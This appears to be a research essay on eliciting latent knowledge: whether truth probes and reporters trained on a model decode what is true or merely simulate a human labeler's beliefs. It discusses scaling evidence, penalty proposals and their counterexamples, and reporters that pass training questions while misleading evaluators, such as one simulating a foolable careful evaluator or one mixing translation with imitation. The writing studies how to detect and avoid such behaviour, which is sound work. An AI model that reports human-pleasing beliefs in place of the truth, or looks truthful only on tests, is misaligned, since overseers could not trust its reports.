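The evidence on how scale affects truth probes is mixed. Bao and colleagues found that probes transferred to negated statements more often in more capable models. Haller and colleagues found that when statements were reworded, the scores of their nonlinear probes fell most steeply in the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B. But when they asked the models directly whether statements were true, larger models were slightly more robust to the rewording. The steep fall may be partly because nonlinear probes are harder to fit to longer activation vectors. None of these models is close to today's strongest, and neither study measured how hard a labeler's beliefs are to decode.

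Truth could lose its advantage if stronger models use concepts further from human ones, because translation would then be more complicated. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that represents a room in terms of physics and a reporter that has to say how many people are in it. The translation gets longer as the model moves from solid bodies to molecules, then to atoms and finally to fields. Suppose that translation takes 1,000 bits in one model and simulation takes 10,000, and that every tenfold increase in the model's size doubles the bits needed for translation but not for simulation. Translation would take 8,000 bits after three increases, still fewer than simulation, but 16,000 after a fourth. An experimenter who measured only the first four models would find that translation took fewer bits in all of them.

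There are two serious replies to this argument. First, simulating the labeler may come to take more than 10,000 bits. If developers use better AI systems to help people label, the person to be simulated becomes more knowledgeable and harder to describe. Second, Christiano and colleagues look for training strategies that work in the worst case, so they accept any coherent counterexample, however unlikely. Their examples show that decoding truth could come to take more bits than simulating the labeler, and they concede that the one about physics isn't realistic. Measurements across a series of models could show whether the number of bits needed to decode truth is rising relative to the number needed for the labeler's beliefs.

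### Penalties and their counterexamples

Developers could try to favor the translator by penalizing some property that human simulators tend to have. A simple penalty on description length fails as the model grows more complex, for the reason just given. A penalty on computation time looks better. The human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, whereas the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and that saving may increase as predictors do more work. The counterexample is a case where human reasoning is easy to reproduce on the training questions. Simulation then takes a fixed amount of time, while the translator has to search through an ever larger model. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than their others, because a cleverly chosen set of questions might avoid it.

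Another penalty targets reporters that depend on results the predictor computes late. In the example of the fake screen that eventually rips, the predictor computes the truth before the person's belief, but the order can be reversed. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera in a way nobody could ever notice, and only then decides whether to take the diamond. Once the predictor has represented the tampering, it has enough information to predict that the person will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it is. The penalty would then favor a reporter that reports the belief. For the same reason, even if truth becomes decodable in an earlier layer than belief on one set of questions, the order may differ on another.

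The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new proposals, some of which resemble the measurements in a capacity sweep. One proposal was to penalize reporters for using too many of the predictor's activations. It fails in much the same way, because determining what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true.

A second proposal was to compress the predictor's state as far as possible while keeping enough to answer people's questions, in the hope that only a truthful reporter could still work. But the shortest code for a set of answers might be based on the human's view of which situations are likely. Such a code would omit everything that means nothing to the human and reproduce the human's errors. Computing it might not be feasible, and the Center expects that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and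 imitate the human in others.

### Reporters that are neither

That last possibility is a problem for any comparison between two labels. Measuring how easily truth and belief can be decoded shows which is easier, but training could settle on something else. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* makes the general point that a reporter could reason for itself in many ways that fit every training question, without simulating a human or translating what the model knows.

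The Alignment Research Center describes several such reporters. In one case, developers reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, to discourage a human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the recordings are the same. A reporter can earn this reward by using the activations as random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers then depend on the internal state but give no information about it.

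Another reporter simulates an evaluator who is somewhat more careful than any who supplied labels but can still be fooled. Developers may get this reporter if they train on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping that it will extrapolate to the truth. It would look truthful on the training questions and on most tests.

A third possibility is a reporter that translates some parts of the predictor and simulates a human for others. Suppose developers train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, hoping that a truthful reporter will need only a small update at each step. At some point a predictor may begin to use a second, quite different way of predicting the world alongside the first. Translating the new part would require a large addition to the reporter all at once, even while that part has little influence. Adding a human simulator for just the new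 part might be simpler, but the reporter would then be truthful about some things and not others.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by comparing more labels. Besides truth and the ordinary labeler's belief, they could measure the cost of decoding what an expert would answer, what an expert with an hour to spare would answer, and what people in general would find plausible. For each added label, they need some questions on which it differs from the truth. A low cost for truth is more informative if all of these alternatives have higher costs. To test for mixtures, experimenters also need to report results by topic and type of question, because an average could hide a reporter that is truthful about geography but imitates people on medicine.

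### What each measurement would support

| Measurement | What a favorable result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Truth has a shorter online code than belief on a balanced sample | Truth is easier to learn to read, for that probe, model and number of labels | Whether the order reverses with more labels; what fine-tuning would do |
| The ranking holds under rewording, negation, translation and new instructions | The result doesn't depend on how the questions are phrased | Whether it holds for answers that take several steps to compute |
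| A probe fitted to uncontroversial facts sides with answers that experts accepted only later | The probe follows more than accepted belief | Questions that nobody has settled |
| Adding the truth direction to activations makes correct answers more likely | The direction influences the model's answers | Whether training will make use of it |
| Separate copies fine-tuned on truth and on belief show a lower excess description length for truth | Truth is easier to train as well as to read | Which one wins when the labels fit both or contain systematic errors |
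| A model fine-tuned only where truth and belief agree gives the true answer where they differ | Training found a truthful reporter for that labeler's mistakes | Other labelers; people too well informed for the test to catch out |
| Across many error rules, the cheaper label usually wins in that test | Decoding cost predicts what training produces | Whether the relation holds in larger models or with other training methods |
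| Truth also costs less than expert opinion and plausibility | Those rivals are less likely to replace truth | Mixed reporters and rivals that nobody thought to measure |
| The gap in favor of truth is stable or growing across a series of models | No sign yet that the models' concepts are moving away from human ones | A later model that predicts the world in a new way |
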